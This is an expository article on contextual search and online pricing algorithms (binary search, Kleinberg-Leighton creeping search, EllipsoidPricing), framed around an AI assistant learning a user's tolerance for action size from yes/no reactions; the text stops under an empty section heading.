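# Learning hidden human values from yes or no reactions: lessons from contextual pricing

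## Hidden values as a vector and reactions as cuts

Contextual search is a problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner makes a series of decisions and gets feedback after each. The learner tries to match a hidden number that depends on the known features of the current situation and on a hidden list of weights. The only feedback is whether its choice was too high. Economists and computer scientists developed the theory mainly for pricing, where a seller posts a price and sees whether a customer buys. An AI system that acts for a person and hears only "fine" or "too much" has much the same problem, because it must work out from these answers what the person cares about and how strongly. Pricing theory has exact results on how fast a learner can do this, so it is a natural place to look for the limits of learning from approval.

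### The model

Suppose an AI assistant manages someone's travel and must decide how large a step to take without asking first. On a numerical scale, drafting a message to the airline might be a step of size 0.1, holding a seat 0.5, and buying a ticket 0.9. The user will accept a larger step when the task is urgent or the step is easy to undo, and a smaller one when a lot of money is at stake.

The user's *value vector* θ is a list of d weights, one for each feature, and the assistant does not know it. The number of features, d, is the dimension of the problem. The game then runs for T rounds (T is the horizon), and each round goes like this:

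1. A *context* x appears, a list of d numbers that describe the present task.
2. The assistant picks a *level* y, the size of the step.
3. The user reacts: yes if y is at or below the *threshold* θ·x, no if y is above it.
4. The assistant incurs a loss that depends on y and the threshold, but does not observe that loss.

The dot product θ·x multiplies each weight by the matching feature and adds up the results. Suppose the user's weights are 0.7 for urgency, −0.5 for cost and 0.4 for reversibility, and a task scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 on the three features. The threshold is 0.42 − 0.10 + 0.28 = 0.60, so holding a seat gets a "fine" and buying the ticket gets a "too much". A more expensive task that scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 has a threshold of 0.41, so even holding a seat gets a "too much". By convention, the length of x (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most 1, which only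 fixes the units.

The learner's *regret* is how much more it loses over all rounds than a learner who knew θ from the start. The loss assigned to each miss is a separate choice, and different losses call for different algorithms.

The same model describes a seller and, with some licence, a doctor:

| Term | Assistant | Seller | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context x | urgency, cost and reversibility of the task | features of the product | the patient's height, age, genes |
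| Value vector θ | how much the user cares about each feature | what each feature adds to the price a buyer will pay | how much each characteristic changes the dose |
| Level y | size of the step | price | dose |
| Threshold θ·x | largest acceptable step | highest acceptable price | ideal dose |
| Yes | "fine" | sale | dose not too high |
| No | "too much" | no sale | dose too high |

The doctor's column fits least well. A "yes" there means only that the patient did not get too much, and too little can be just as dangerous. With the blood thinner warfarin, doctors read a number, a clotting measure called the INR, and usually aim to keep it between 2.0 and 3.0. According to *Pharmacogenetic-Guided Algorithm to Improve Daily Dose of Warfarin in Elder Han-Chinese Population*, a reading above that range brings a high risk of bleeding, and one below it a high risk of clots. Cosson, Fusco and colleagues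 (2026) accordingly call their one-bit version of dosing "idealized" in *Contextual Search and Bilateral Trade with a Trace-Square-Root Potential*.

### Origins in pricing and dosing

The pricing problem originally had no features. In 2003 Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton studied a seller who offers the same item, such as a song, to one buyer after another. The IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits them with starting the study of learning from posted prices. They considered buyers with identical valuations, random valuations, and valuations chosen by an adversary.

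Features entered pricing models through online advertising. When somebody opens a web page, an ad exchange passes data about the visitor and the page to advertisers, who bid for the space. Often only one advertiser is interested, and then the publisher's revenue depends entirely on the minimum price it sets. *Repeated Contextual Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2014) models the advertiser's value as a weighted sum of these features. *Feature-Based Dynamic Pricing* (Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2020) is motivated by a wider set of markets, including Airbnb stays, flash sales and consumer loans. Nearly every item in these markets is different, so a seller has to learn what the features are worth instead of pricing each item from its own history.

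The second application came from medicine. In *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, Bastani and Bayati (2015) tested a learning algorithm on a simplified dosing problem in which a wrong first dose can lead to stroke or bleeding. In *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016) then treated dosing and pricing as two cases of one search problem. They note that the right dose of some anticoagulants varies by up to a factor of ten between patients. The name "contextual search" comes from *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (Paes Leme and Schneider, 2018).

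*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies a related problem, in which an AI agent does a series of tasks for one human and tries to surprise them in as few tasks as possible. After each surprise the human demonstrates the right behaviour, which gives the agent far more information than the yes or no the travel assistant gets.

### Cuts, the knowledge set and width

With two features, every possible value vector is a point in a plane. The points for which θ·x equals y form a straight line. If the user says "fine", θ lies on that line or on the side with higher thresholds. If the user says "too much", θ lies on the other side. With more features, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface of higher dimension, and each side of it is a *half-space*. The context fixes the hyperplane's orientation, and the learner's level only shifts it without turning it.

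The *knowledge set* contains every value vector consistent with all reactions so far. Each reaction makes a *cut*, removing the part of the set that lies in the wrong half-space. Because the cuts are flat, a knowledge set that starts out convex (without dents or holes) stays convex, which is why so much of the theory is geometry. A single reaction also reveals the answers to many other questions. A buyer who refuses a price would refuse every higher one, and a buyer who accepts it would accept every lower one, as Lykouris, Nietert and colleagues point out in *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers* (2025).

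For a given context, the knowledge set allows a range of thresholds. The *width* is the gap between the highest and lowest thresholds, and it measures how unsure the learner is about that context.

Without cost, the travel example has two weights, one on urgency and one on reversibility. The assistant's initial knowledge set contains every pair of weights between 0 and 1, so it is a square of area 1. The true weights are 0.7 on urgency and 0.4 on reversibility.

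In the first round, the task is very urgent and impossible to undo, so x = (1, 0). The threshold equals the first weight, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the width is 1. The assistant picks the midpoint, 0.5, and the user says "fine". This rules out every value vector with a first weight below 0.5, leaving half the square.

The second task is fairly urgent and easy to undo, with x = (0.6, 0.8). The lowest threshold still possible is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.3 and the highest is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, a width of 1.1. The assistant again picks the midpoint, 0.85. The true threshold is 0.42 + 0.32 = 0.74, so the user says "too much". This slanted cut leaves a four-sided region of area 0.25.

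The third task is not urgent and is completely reversible, with x = (0, 1). The threshold is now the second weight, which the slanted cut has already limited to at most 0.69. The assistant picks 0.35, close to the midpoint, and gets a "fine". The remaining region is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.35), (0.95, 0.35) and (0.5, 0.69) and an area of about 0.076.

The three reactions, one bit each, have removed 92% of the square. The third also lowered the largest possible weight on urgency from 1 to 0.95, even though urgency played no part in that task, because the second reaction had linked the two weights. The remaining uncertainty depends on the task. The width would be 0.27 if the second task came up again and 0.45 if the first did.

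### Order notation and potentials

Guarantees in this field bound how fast regret grows with the number of features and rounds. A quantity is O(g) if it stays below some constant multiple of g, and Ω(g) if it stays above some positive constant multiple of g. If one algorithm achieves regret O(g) and every algorithm has regret Ω(g) in some cases, then g is the best possible growth rate up to a constant factor, which is written Θ(g).

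*Optimal Contextual Pricing and Extensions* (Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider, 2020) gives a pricing algorithm with regret O(d log log T + d log d), against a lower bound of Ω(d log log T). For a fixed number of features d, the two bounds grow at the same rate in the number of rounds T. That growth is extremely slow. With base-2 logarithms, log log T is only about 4.3 after a million rounds. Order notation hides constant factors, so we cannot use the bound to predict how many times a particular user will say "too much". Some papers write O with a subscript d to show that the hidden constant may depend on d. Such a constant could be very large, since 2 to the power d is over a million with 20 features.

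Researchers mostly prove such bounds with a *potential*, a number that measures how much uncertainty is left. The simplest case is binary search with a single feature. The hidden threshold lies in an interval of length 1, and the learner always guesses the midpoint. When the interval has length L, the guess is off by at most L/2, and the reaction cuts exactly L/2 from the interval. So if the loss is the size of the error, the loss in each round is at most the fall in L. Since L starts at 1 and cannot go below 0, the total loss is at most 1, however many rounds there are.

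With two features, area is the obvious replacement for length, but it fails because a region can have a tiny area and still be wide in some direction. Lobel and colleagues illustrate this with a thin rectangle. Suppose it is 1 long and 0.01 wide. A cut along its length and a cut across its middle both halve the area, but the lengthwise cut leaves the width along the long side at 1, so the learner knows no more than before about any context that points in that direction.

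Perimeter is a better candidate, because it is proportional to the average width over all directions. But it also fails, for a long sliver that is pointed at both ends and has width w in the direction of the current context. The loss can be of order w, while a lengthwise cut shortens the perimeter only by order w². Paes Leme and Schneider therefore track both the perimeter and the square root of the area, and choose each level so that at least one falls by enough to offset the loss. Much of the later progress in contextual search has come from finding better potentials.

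### What the model assumes

The basic model rests on five assumptions, and people's actual values put several of them in doubt.

- The learner knows the features. The assistant can measure urgency, cost and reversibility before it acts, and nothing else affects the threshold.
- The threshold is linear in the features, that is, a weighted sum of them.
- The value vector is fixed. It is the same in round 1 and round T, and it is one vector, not a different one for each person who answers.
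- The answers are truthful. The user says "fine" exactly when the level is at or below the threshold, without trying to influence what the assistant does later.
- Nature chooses the contexts. "Nature" is the literature's word for whatever produces them, and it may be an adversary.

Linearity has some support in practice. In marketing, explaining a product's value by its features is a standard approach called hedonic pricing. In medicine, *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* describes the genetic dosing formulas for warfarin as linear regression equations. One of them, from *Height, VKORC1 1173, and CYP2C9 Genotypes Determine Warfarin Dose for Pediatric Patients*, starts from −0.018 milligrams a day, adds 0.023 for each centimetre of the child's height, and subtracts 0.653 for one gene variant and 0.46 for another. A child 110 centimetres tall with only the first variant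 would get about 1.86 milligrams a day. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in dose, so the weighted sum leaves about a quarter of it unexplained. A linear model can also include some interactions, for example by counting "urgent and reversible" as a separate feature, but each added feature raises d.

Truthful answers matter because a cut is permanent. If the user had said "too much" by mistake in the first round of the worked example, the assistant would have discarded every value vector with a first weight above 0.5, including the true one, and no later answer could have brought it back. Castiglioni and Stradi (2026), in *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing*, call the cutting algorithms "fundamentally fragile" for this reason. The single fixed vector is also a strong assumption, and Lykouris and colleagues consider it a crucial limitation for a seller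 with many different customers.

### Random and adversarial contexts

Amin and colleagues assumed that each context is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that the draws vary in every direction. These assumptions let the seller learn the weights by averaging. If the seller picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability of a sale equals the buyer's value, so recording a sale as 1 and a refusal as 0 gives the right value on average. Over many rounds the errors cancel, and the seller can estimate the weights. Their algorithm posts random prices in an opening phase, then stops learning and sets prices using its estimates. With the setting they recommend for a truthful buyer, the opening phase takes about 10,000 rounds out of a million.

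A separate learning phase doesn't help if the contexts can change afterwards. Suppose the assistant's first thousand tasks are all urgent and irreversible, x = (1, 0). It can learn the weight on urgency almost exactly and still know nothing about the weight on reversibility. When a task with x = (0, 1) arrives, the width in that direction is as large as it was at the start. Cohen and colleagues let nature choose the features adversarially partly because some features may stay at zero for most of the horizon and matter only near the end, and others may always appear together. A guarantee for the worst possible sequence also holds for every other sequence, including one that drifts as the user gives the assistant new kinds of work.

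The adversarial version also changes the goal. The learner may never see the contexts it would need to find θ exactly, but it doesn't have to, because uncertainty about a feature's weight causes no loss until that feature appears. In each round, the algorithm must decide whether it has enough information about the current context.

In adaptive surveys (the field is called conjoint analysis), market researchers write the product descriptions themselves, so they can aim each question at whatever they know least about. Their job is easier than that of a seller or an assistant, who can't choose the contexts.

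### Why a label is easier to learn from

Contextual search resembles standard classification, except that the learner's own choice determines what it can find out. In classification, the learner sees x and guesses whether θ·x is positive or negative. A spam filter, for example, gets the correct label whatever it guessed, so it always learns whether it was wrong. In contextual search, a seller who charges the lowest value that the knowledge set allows is certain to make the sale and learns nothing from it. Similarly, an assistant that always takes the smallest step its knowledge set allows would hear "fine" every time, and its knowledge set would never shrink.

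The learner also never sees its loss. The user says "fine" to a level of 0.5 whether the threshold is 0.51 or 0.95, so the assistant cannot tell whether its choice was nearly perfect or too cautious. After a refusal, a seller knows that the sale is lost, but not what it would have been worth.

Lobel and colleagues show that the usual proof fails because the learner can't tell which of its guesses were mistakes. A guess is a mistake if it misses the threshold by more than some tolerance ε. If the learner could see its mistakes, it would choose levels that split the volume of the knowledge set in half, and cut only after a mistake. Each cut would then pass at least ε away from the true θ, so the knowledge set would always contain a ball of radius ε around θ. The volume would halve with every mistake but never fall below the volume of that ball, so the number of mistakes would be O(d log(1/ε)).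 A real learner that cuts after every reaction may make some cuts arbitrarily close to θ. The knowledge set may then no longer contain the whole ball, so the ball's volume can't be used to bound the number of mistakes.

Castiglioni and Stradi give some idea of how much the missing information matters. They first solve a version of robust pricing in which the seller also learns whether the price was close to the buyer's value, a signal they call proximity feedback. Without this signal, the part of their regret bound that grows with time increases from d log T to d² log T. These are upper bounds for one family of algorithms, so another method might have less regret.

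## What counts as a mistake

Researchers mostly use one of three loss functions to measure how bad a wrong level is. In the formulas, y is the level and θ·x is the threshold.

- The *ε-ball loss* is 1 if |y − θ·x| > ε, and 0 otherwise. The learner has a fixed tolerance ε, and every miss beyond it counts the same. Lobel and colleagues use this loss.
- The *symmetric loss* is |y − θ·x|, the distance between the level and the threshold in either direction. Liu and colleagues give drug dosing as an example.
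- The *pricing loss* is θ·x − y if y ≤ θ·x, and θ·x if y > θ·x. A seller who charges too little loses the difference, and one who charges too much loses the whole sale.

Each loss fits a different kind of user. The ε-ball loss fits someone who doesn't notice small misjudgements but has to redo the job after any larger one. The symmetric loss fits someone for whom an assistant that is too timid is as bad as one that is too bold, because they waste time either approving things it could have done alone or undoing things it shouldn't have done. The pricing loss fits someone who cancels the whole task when the assistant oversteps, so that the round produces nothing.

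The table compares them for the travel task with a threshold of 0.60, with ε set to 0.05.

| Level | Reaction | ε-ball loss | Symmetric loss | Pricing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | fine | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.58 | fine | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.62 | too much | 0 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | too much | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A level of 0.62 is nearly perfect under the first two losses. Under the pricing loss it is as bad as 0.90.

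### Binary search under each loss

Suppose the assistant gets this same task in every round. The context no longer matters, and the only unknown is a number between 0 and 1, so the assistant can use binary search.

With ε = 0.01, only the first six midpoints can be mistakes under the ε-ball loss, because from the seventh on the midpoint is within 0.008 of the threshold. In general, binary search makes about log₂(1/ε) mistakes. No deterministic method can do much better. Whatever level the learner tries, an adversary can give the reaction that leaves the longer side of the interval and rule out thresholds within ε of that level. The level is then certain to be a mistake, and nearly half the interval remains for the next round. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can force five mistakes this way.

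Under the symmetric loss, as the potential argument in the previous section showed, binary search loses at most 1 in total.

Under the pricing loss, binary search needs a small change, because a seller who keeps trying midpoints keeps risking refusals. In the one-feature strategy that Cohen and colleagues describe, the seller does a binary search until the interval is shorter than 1/T, then charges the lower end in every remaining round. The search takes about log₂ T rounds, each of which can lose a sale worth at most 1. After that, the seller loses less than 1/T per round, or less than 1 in total. The regret is therefore O(log T).

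The loss can be that large. Xu's *Dynamic Pricing in Different Valuation Models* gives the example of a buyer whose value is exactly 1/2. The buyer accepts the first price, 1/2, but every later midpoint is too high. With a million rounds, the seller gets 19 refusals in a row and loses 9.5. Most of those prices were extremely close to the right one, but each refusal lost the whole sale, worth 1/2.

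### Creeping up from the safe end

In 2003 Kleinberg and Leighton found a much better strategy for the pricing loss. A price slightly too low costs almost nothing, so the seller should approach the threshold from below, in small steps, and put up with learning more slowly. Xu calls a simple version of it "squaring search". For the travel assistant, it works like this:

1. Start with the interval from a = 0 to b = 1 and a step size s of 1/2.
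2. Try a + s, then a + 2s, and so on, until the user says "too much".
3. Make the last accepted level the new a and the refused level the new b, and replace s by s².
4. Repeat until the interval is shorter than 1/T, then choose a in every remaining round.

Here is the search when the threshold is 0.60 and there are a million rounds. To keep the first stage simple, suppose the assistant already knows that a level of 1 is too much.

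| Step size | "Fine" | "Too much" | Interval afterwards | Pricing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.10 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1/16 | 1 | 1 | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.64 |
| 1/256 | 9 | 1 | 0.5977 to 0.6016 | 0.76 |
| 1/65,536 | 153 | 1 | 0.000015 long | 0.78 |
| 1/65,536² | 39,321 | 1 | shorter than 1/T | 0.78 |
| stays at a | 960,510 | 0 | unchanged | 0.0001 |

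The cautious search loses about 3.66 in total, of which 3.00 comes from its five refusals. Binary search on the same threshold gets ten refusals and loses about 6.72. The gap is wider in Xu's example, where the threshold is exactly 1/2 and the losses are 2.5 for the cautious search and 9.5 for binary search.

The table also shows why the regret grows so slowly. If a stage's step is s, the previous step was √s, and the stage begins with an interval of about that length. The interval has room for at most 1/√s accepted levels, each at most √s below the threshold, so together they add at most 1 to the regret. The stage also has at most one refusal, which adds at most 1. Each stage therefore adds at most 2, however small its steps.

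Each step is the square of the one before, so the steps shrink from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. The number of halvings doubles each time, so the steps fall below 1/T after only about log₂ log₂ T stages, which gives regret O(log log T). If the horizon grew from a million rounds to a trillion, the cautious search in Xu's example would get one more refusal, while binary search would go from 19 refusals to 39.

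Shrinking the steps even faster would mean fewer refusals, but the losses from accepted levels would outweigh that benefit. If the learner cubed the interval's length to get the next step, an interval of length w would have room for 1/w² accepted levels, each up to w too low. The total loss could be about 1/w, which grows without limit as the interval shrinks.

### Why no method does better

Kleinberg and Leighton also showed that no strategy can beat log log T by more than a constant factor. *Online Decision Problems with Large Strategy Sets* (Kleinberg, 2005) gives the full proof. In the proof, the buyer's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then stays fixed. The rounds are divided into phases, each of which ends at the first refusal or after N − 1 offers, whichever comes first. N is 2 in the first phase and is squared for each new phase, giving 4, 16, 256 and so on.

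A phase can end in N ways, because the buyer may refuse any one of the N − 1 offers or accept them all. Multiplying the possibilities from phase to phase shows that the seller begins each phase with one of at most N possible intervals. These intervals don't overlap and all lie between 0 and 1, so the seller's interval is at least 1/(4N) long with probability at least 3/4.

The seller plans a rising sequence of prices for the phase. If the sequence goes past the middle of the interval, the value has an even chance of lying in the lower half, in which case the phase ends in a refusal and the seller loses the whole sale. If the sequence stops short of the middle, the value has an even chance of lying in the upper half, in which case the buyer accepts all N − 1 offers. Those offers are on average at least 1/(16N) too low, and the shortfalls add up to at least 1/32. After allowing for unusually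 short intervals and very low values, Kleinberg derives an expected loss of at least 1/128 in every phase.

The number of phases that fit into T rounds grows like log log T, so the regret must too. Choosing prices at random doesn't help, because a randomised strategy is a mixture of deterministic ones.

The proof settles the growth rate but gives only a weak lower bound on the actual loss. A million rounds contain five full phases, so the proof guarantees a loss of at least 5/128, or about 0.04, while the cautious search lost 3.66 in the example. Paes Leme and Schneider point out that with d features, an adversary can show one feature at a time, giving the learner d separate problems. This explains the lower bound of Ω(d log log T) mentioned earlier.

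### The jump at the threshold

The jump in loss at the threshold makes pricing harder, because even the tiniest overstep causes a substantial loss. Asymmetry alone makes little difference. Suppose an overstep causes 100 times the loss of being too timid by the same amount, but still in proportion to its size. The loss is then never more than 100 times the symmetric loss, so binary search loses at most 100 in total over any horizon T. For any fixed number of features d, Paes Leme and Schneider prove constant regret when the loss is a positive power of the distance. When every overstep causes the same fixed loss, their bound is O(log log T).

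A recent result on two-sided markets shows how much the learner's goal matters. *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that quotes prices to one seller and one buyer and sees only whether each accepts. If the platform's only goal is for the two to trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, any price between the cost and the value is perfect. A binary search finds one with little loss. If the gap between cost and value is 0.1, at most three rounds can fail, for a total loss of at most 0.3. A narrower gap is harder to hit, but each failure also loses less, and the total loss, or regret, never exceeds 1.

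If the platform wants profit instead, it has to charge the buyer as much and pay the seller as little as each will accept. The best possible regret is then Θ(log log T), even though the traders and their reactions are the same. So an assistant's job is easier when its user is equally happy with any step in some range than when it has to get as close as possible to the limit of what the user will accept.

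### Few questions, few costly errors, and knowing θ

Asking few questions, making few serious errors, and finding θ exactly are different goals, though they are easy to confuse. A learner can do well on one and badly on the others.

In the example, binary search needs 16 reactions to locate the threshold to within 1/65,536, and eight of them are refusals. The cautious search needs 168 reactions to get equally close, but only four are refusals. The cautious search is better if the damage from oversteps burdens the user more than having to answer does, and otherwise binary search is better.

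Neither search finds θ, the user's weights on urgency, cost and reversibility. Even if the assistant learned the threshold perfectly, it would have only one equation for the three weights, 0.6θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ + 0.7θ₃ = 0.60. Another user, with weights 1, 0 and 0, cares only about urgency but also has a threshold of 0.60, and would give the same million reactions. Their thresholds differ on the more expensive task from the previous section, which scored 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The first user's threshold there is 0.41 and the second's is 0.60, a difference that more rounds on the original task could not reveal.

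In the extreme case, a feature never appears in any task. For example, a fourth feature could measure how much private information a step would reveal to other companies. If none of the million tasks revealed any, the regret would still be 3.66, but a weight that could be anything from −1 to 1 at the start could still be anything in that range at the end. On a later task that scores 0.5 on this feature, the width would be 1 even if the assistant knew the other three weights exactly.

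Regret is still a sensible measure for a seller, who doesn't need to know the value of a feature that no product has. For an assistant, though, low regret is evidence only about the mix of tasks it has done, and it doesn't prove that the assistant understands the user's values.

### When an overstep cannot be undone

When the user's "too much" comes after the assistant has bought a non-refundable ticket or deleted the only copy of a contract, the pricing loss is the closest fit of the three, since even a slight overstep can be serious. However, the loss from an overstep is θ·x, which is smallest on the tasks where the user will tolerate least. That makes sense for a seller, who loses less by failing to sell a song than by failing to sell a car, but it is backwards for the assistant. If the threshold is 0.05 for deleting files and 0.90 for drafting messages, going too far with the files would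 count as a much smaller loss than going too far with the messages.

A fixed penalty M for every overstep fixes this. The growth rate is still log log T, but each refusal now adds M to the loss, which can change which strategy is best. If M is 1,000 and a perfect round is worth at most 1, the cautious search loses 5,000 to its five refusals over a million rounds. A more timid assistant could move up in equal steps of about 0.0007 until its first refusal, then stay at the last accepted level. It would lose M once, plus at most about 1,414 from being too low, for a total of at most about 2,414. Never taking any step would lose 600,000, so some exploration is clearly worthwhile.

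This changes once M is larger than the number of rounds. An assistant that never takes a step loses at most 1 per round, or a million in total, while trying any level that could give it information risks a larger loss. To minimise its worst-case regret, it should never try one. More generally, it should stop testing once M exceeds the width multiplied by the number of rounds left. With a width of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds left, the limit is 100.

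Averaging over possible thresholds instead of assuming the worst case gives the same limit. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length w. Raising the level by a small amount δ gains at most δ in each remaining round. It also has a δ/w chance of an overstep, which does damage M, so the expected damage is Mδ/w. The total gain can exceed the expected damage only if M is less than w times the number of rounds left.

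The O(log log T) guarantee still holds in these cases, but its constant includes M, and the guarantee doesn't help a user whose horizon is too short to make up for one disaster. If the loss from a refusal grows with the horizon, regret can grow faster than O(log log T). For example, a user might switch the assistant off for good after the first "too much", with a threshold equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An assistant that settles at level y survives with probability 1 − y, so it earns about y(1 − y) per round on average. The best choice is y = 1/2, which earns 0.25. An assistant that knew the threshold would earn 0.50 on average, so any algorithm's expected regret is at least 0.25 per round.

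In all these calculations, the assistant can test a level only by acting on it. If it can ask "may I buy this ticket?" before buying, a user who says "no" loses a moment's attention instead of the price of the ticket. The number of questions then matters most, so binary search is again a good strategy.

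## Cutting an ellipsoid: the first method for many features

The obvious way to extend binary search to several features is to try the midpoint of the thresholds that remain possible, as the travel assistant did with its square of weights. Cohen and colleagues call this rule PolytopePricing, because the cuts carve the knowledge set into a polytope, a solid with flat sides. The learner sets a tolerance ε and then does the following in each round:

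1. Work out the lowest and highest thresholds that the knowledge set allows in context x.
2. If the width is at most ε, choose the lowest threshold, which is certain to get a yes, and make no cut. This level is the *exploit price*.
3. If the width is more than ε, choose the midpoint, which is the *explore price*, and cut the knowledge set according to the reaction.

The names come from selling but apply to any kind of level. For the travel assistant, an exploit price is a step it already knows is acceptable, and an explore price is one that tests what is acceptable.

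Cohen and colleagues prove that the rule's worst-case regret is Ω(R·a^d·ln T) for any tolerance, where R is the largest possible length of θ and a is some constant above 1. The regret can therefore grow exponentially with the number of features, even though each test halves the range of thresholds for the current task.

### How refusals can teach almost nothing

A small version of their proof uses 16 features. Each task scores 0.5 on four of them and 0 on the other twelve. The learner knows at the start that every weight is between 1 and 2, and the true weights are all 1.

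The threshold for the first task could be anything from 2 to 4, so the learner tries 3. The true threshold is 2, so the user says "too much". Suppose the second task shares at most two features with the first. Its threshold would be 4 if all four of its features had weight 2. If every other weight were 1, the first task's threshold would then be at most 0.5 × (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 3, which is consistent with the refusal. The range for the second task is still 2 to 4, so the learner tries 3 again and gets another refusal.

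The same thing happens with every later task, as long as no two tasks share more than two features. With 16 features, nature can choose 140 such tasks. The learner is exactly as unsure on the last task as on the first, and each refusal has caused a pricing loss of 2.

Nature can then show the 16 features one at a time. The learner tries 1.5 for each and gets a refusal, so every weight must now be between 1 and 1.5. The knowledge set is now the original box at half the size, and the 140 tasks can start again. This cycle repeats until the widths fall below ε, which produces the ln T in the theorem. A large tolerance doesn't help either, because with ε = 2 the learner would always choose the lowest threshold, and it would lose 2 in every round if the weights were all 2 instead of 1.

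In the general proof, each task involves a quarter of the features, and no two tasks share more than an eighth of all the features. Such tasks are easy to find when there are many features. With 200 features, two random tasks overlap too much only about once in 800,000 tries. Each task that nature picks therefore rules out about one in 800,000 of the possible tasks, so nature can pick at least 800,000 before none are left. With 400 features, it can pick at least about 30 billion.

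Cohen and colleagues state the constant a as 1.2, but this comes from a slip in their appendix. They estimate that the chance of too large an overlap shrinks like 1.69^(−d), while a direct count gives about 1.05^(−d). Their construction therefore supports a constant of about 1.05 for carefully chosen tasks, or 1.03 for random ones. The theorem still holds because it only needs a constant above 1, but this sequence of tasks becomes a serious problem with hundreds of features rather than dozens.

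In *Ellipsoids for Contextual Dynamic Pricing*, Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme (2017) say the failure occurs because explore prices remove too small a fraction of the knowledge set. In their slides, they describe this as shaving the corners off a polytope. In the example with 200 features, none of the 800,000 refusals cuts into the half-size box, which contains 1/2^200 of the original volume, so a refusal removes on average less than 0.02% of the remaining volume.

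### Rounding up to an ellipsoid

In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan used shrinking ellipsoids to prove that computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. (A linear program maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints.) Cohen and colleagues adapted his idea to pricing in 2016. After each cut in their algorithm, EllipsoidPricing, the learner replaces the remaining region with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, known as the Löwner-John ellipsoid.

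An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, and two things describe it completely. One is its centre a, a list of d numbers. The other is a d × d matrix A that records how far it stretches in each direction. It contains every θ for which (θ − a)′A⁻¹(θ − a) ≤ 1, where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. The lengths of its axes, measured from the centre, are its radii, and they are the square roots of A's eigenvalues. The learner can start with a ball of radius R around zero, for which a = 0 and A is R² times the identity matrix. Each round then goes like this:

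1. Compute √(x′Ax). The possible thresholds run from x·a − √(x′Ax) to x·a + √(x′Ax), so the width is 2√(x′Ax).
2. If the width is at most ε, choose the exploit price x·a − √(x′Ax) and leave the ellipsoid alone.
3. If the width is more than ε, choose the explore price x·a.
4. After an explore price, compute b = Ax/√(x′Ax), which points from the centre to the place on the surface with the highest threshold. Move the centre to a + b/(d + 1) after a yes, or to a − b/(d + 1) after a no.
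5. Replace A with d²/(d² − 1) × (A − 2/(d + 1) × bb′), where bb′ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢbⱼ.

The explore price is still the midpoint of the range. Because an ellipsoid is symmetric, a cut at the midpoint always goes through the centre and removes exactly half the volume. In a polytope, the midpoint can lie far out in a corner.

The update of A also doesn't depend on the reaction. A yes and a no move the centre in opposite directions but leave an ellipsoid of the same shape. The number of tests the learner makes therefore depends only on the contexts, not on the user's values.

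EllipsoidPricing is also simple to compute. Each round takes a few matrix multiplications, and the method stores d² + d numbers however long it runs, which is 12 for the travel assistant's three features. PolytopePricing has to solve two linear programs every round, and each test adds a constraint to them.

### One cut by hand

Suppose there are two features, and the learner knows only that θ lies in a disc of radius 1 around zero. Then a = (0, 0) and A is the identity matrix. The first task has x = (1, 0), so its threshold is the first weight. Since x′Ax = 1, the threshold is between −1 and 1, and the width is 2. (A negative threshold means that the user won't accept any step.) The learner tries 0 and the user says "fine".

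This leaves the right half of the disc. The vector b is (1, 0) and d is 2, so the centre moves by 1/3, to (1/3, 0). In the new matrix, the entry for the first feature is 4/3 × (1 − 2/3) = 4/9, and the entry for the second is 4/3. The other two entries are 0, so the radii are the square roots of 4/9 and 4/3, which are 2/3 and about 1.155.

The new ellipse touches the half-disc at its three extreme points, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its area is 2/3 × 1.155 ≈ 77% of the disc's. The cut removed 50%, and the rounding put 27% back. The ellipse is narrower than the disc in the first direction but longer in the second. The learner knew from the beginning that the second weight can't be more than 1, but the ellipse allows values up to 1.155.

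If the learner kept cutting in the same direction, the distortion would get much worse. After ten cuts the first radius would be 0.017 and the second 4.2, even though the area had fallen by 93%. The tolerance prevents this. Suppose ε is 0.01 and nature alternates between two tasks, x = (1, 0) and x = (0, 1), staying with each until the learner stops testing it.

| Tests | Width on first task | Width on second task |
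|---|---|---|
| start | 2 | 2 |
| 14 on the first task | 0.007 | 15 |
| 19 on the second | 0.105 | 0.007 |
| 6 on the first | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 2 on the second | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 1 on the first | 0.008 | 0.008 |

While the learner tests one task, it becomes less sure about the other, so it has to return to that one. Each return is shorter than the last. After 42 tests the ellipse is a disc again, with a radius of 0.004, and no task can lead to another test.

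The learner must also ignore some informative reactions. Niu, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Online Pricing with Reserve Price Constraint for Personal Data Markets*, studied sellers who have a minimum price for each product. Sometimes the minimum is above the exploit price, and the buyer's reaction then contains information even though the width is already below ε. They prove that a seller who cuts the ellipsoid in these cases can have regret proportional to T. In their example, only the first feature appears in the first half of the rounds, with minimum prices at the midpoint. The width for the second feature meanwhile grows exponentially, and the seller needs a fixed share of the remaining rounds to reduce it again. With two features, every 100 needless cuts lead to about 35 extra tests.

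### Why the number of tests is limited

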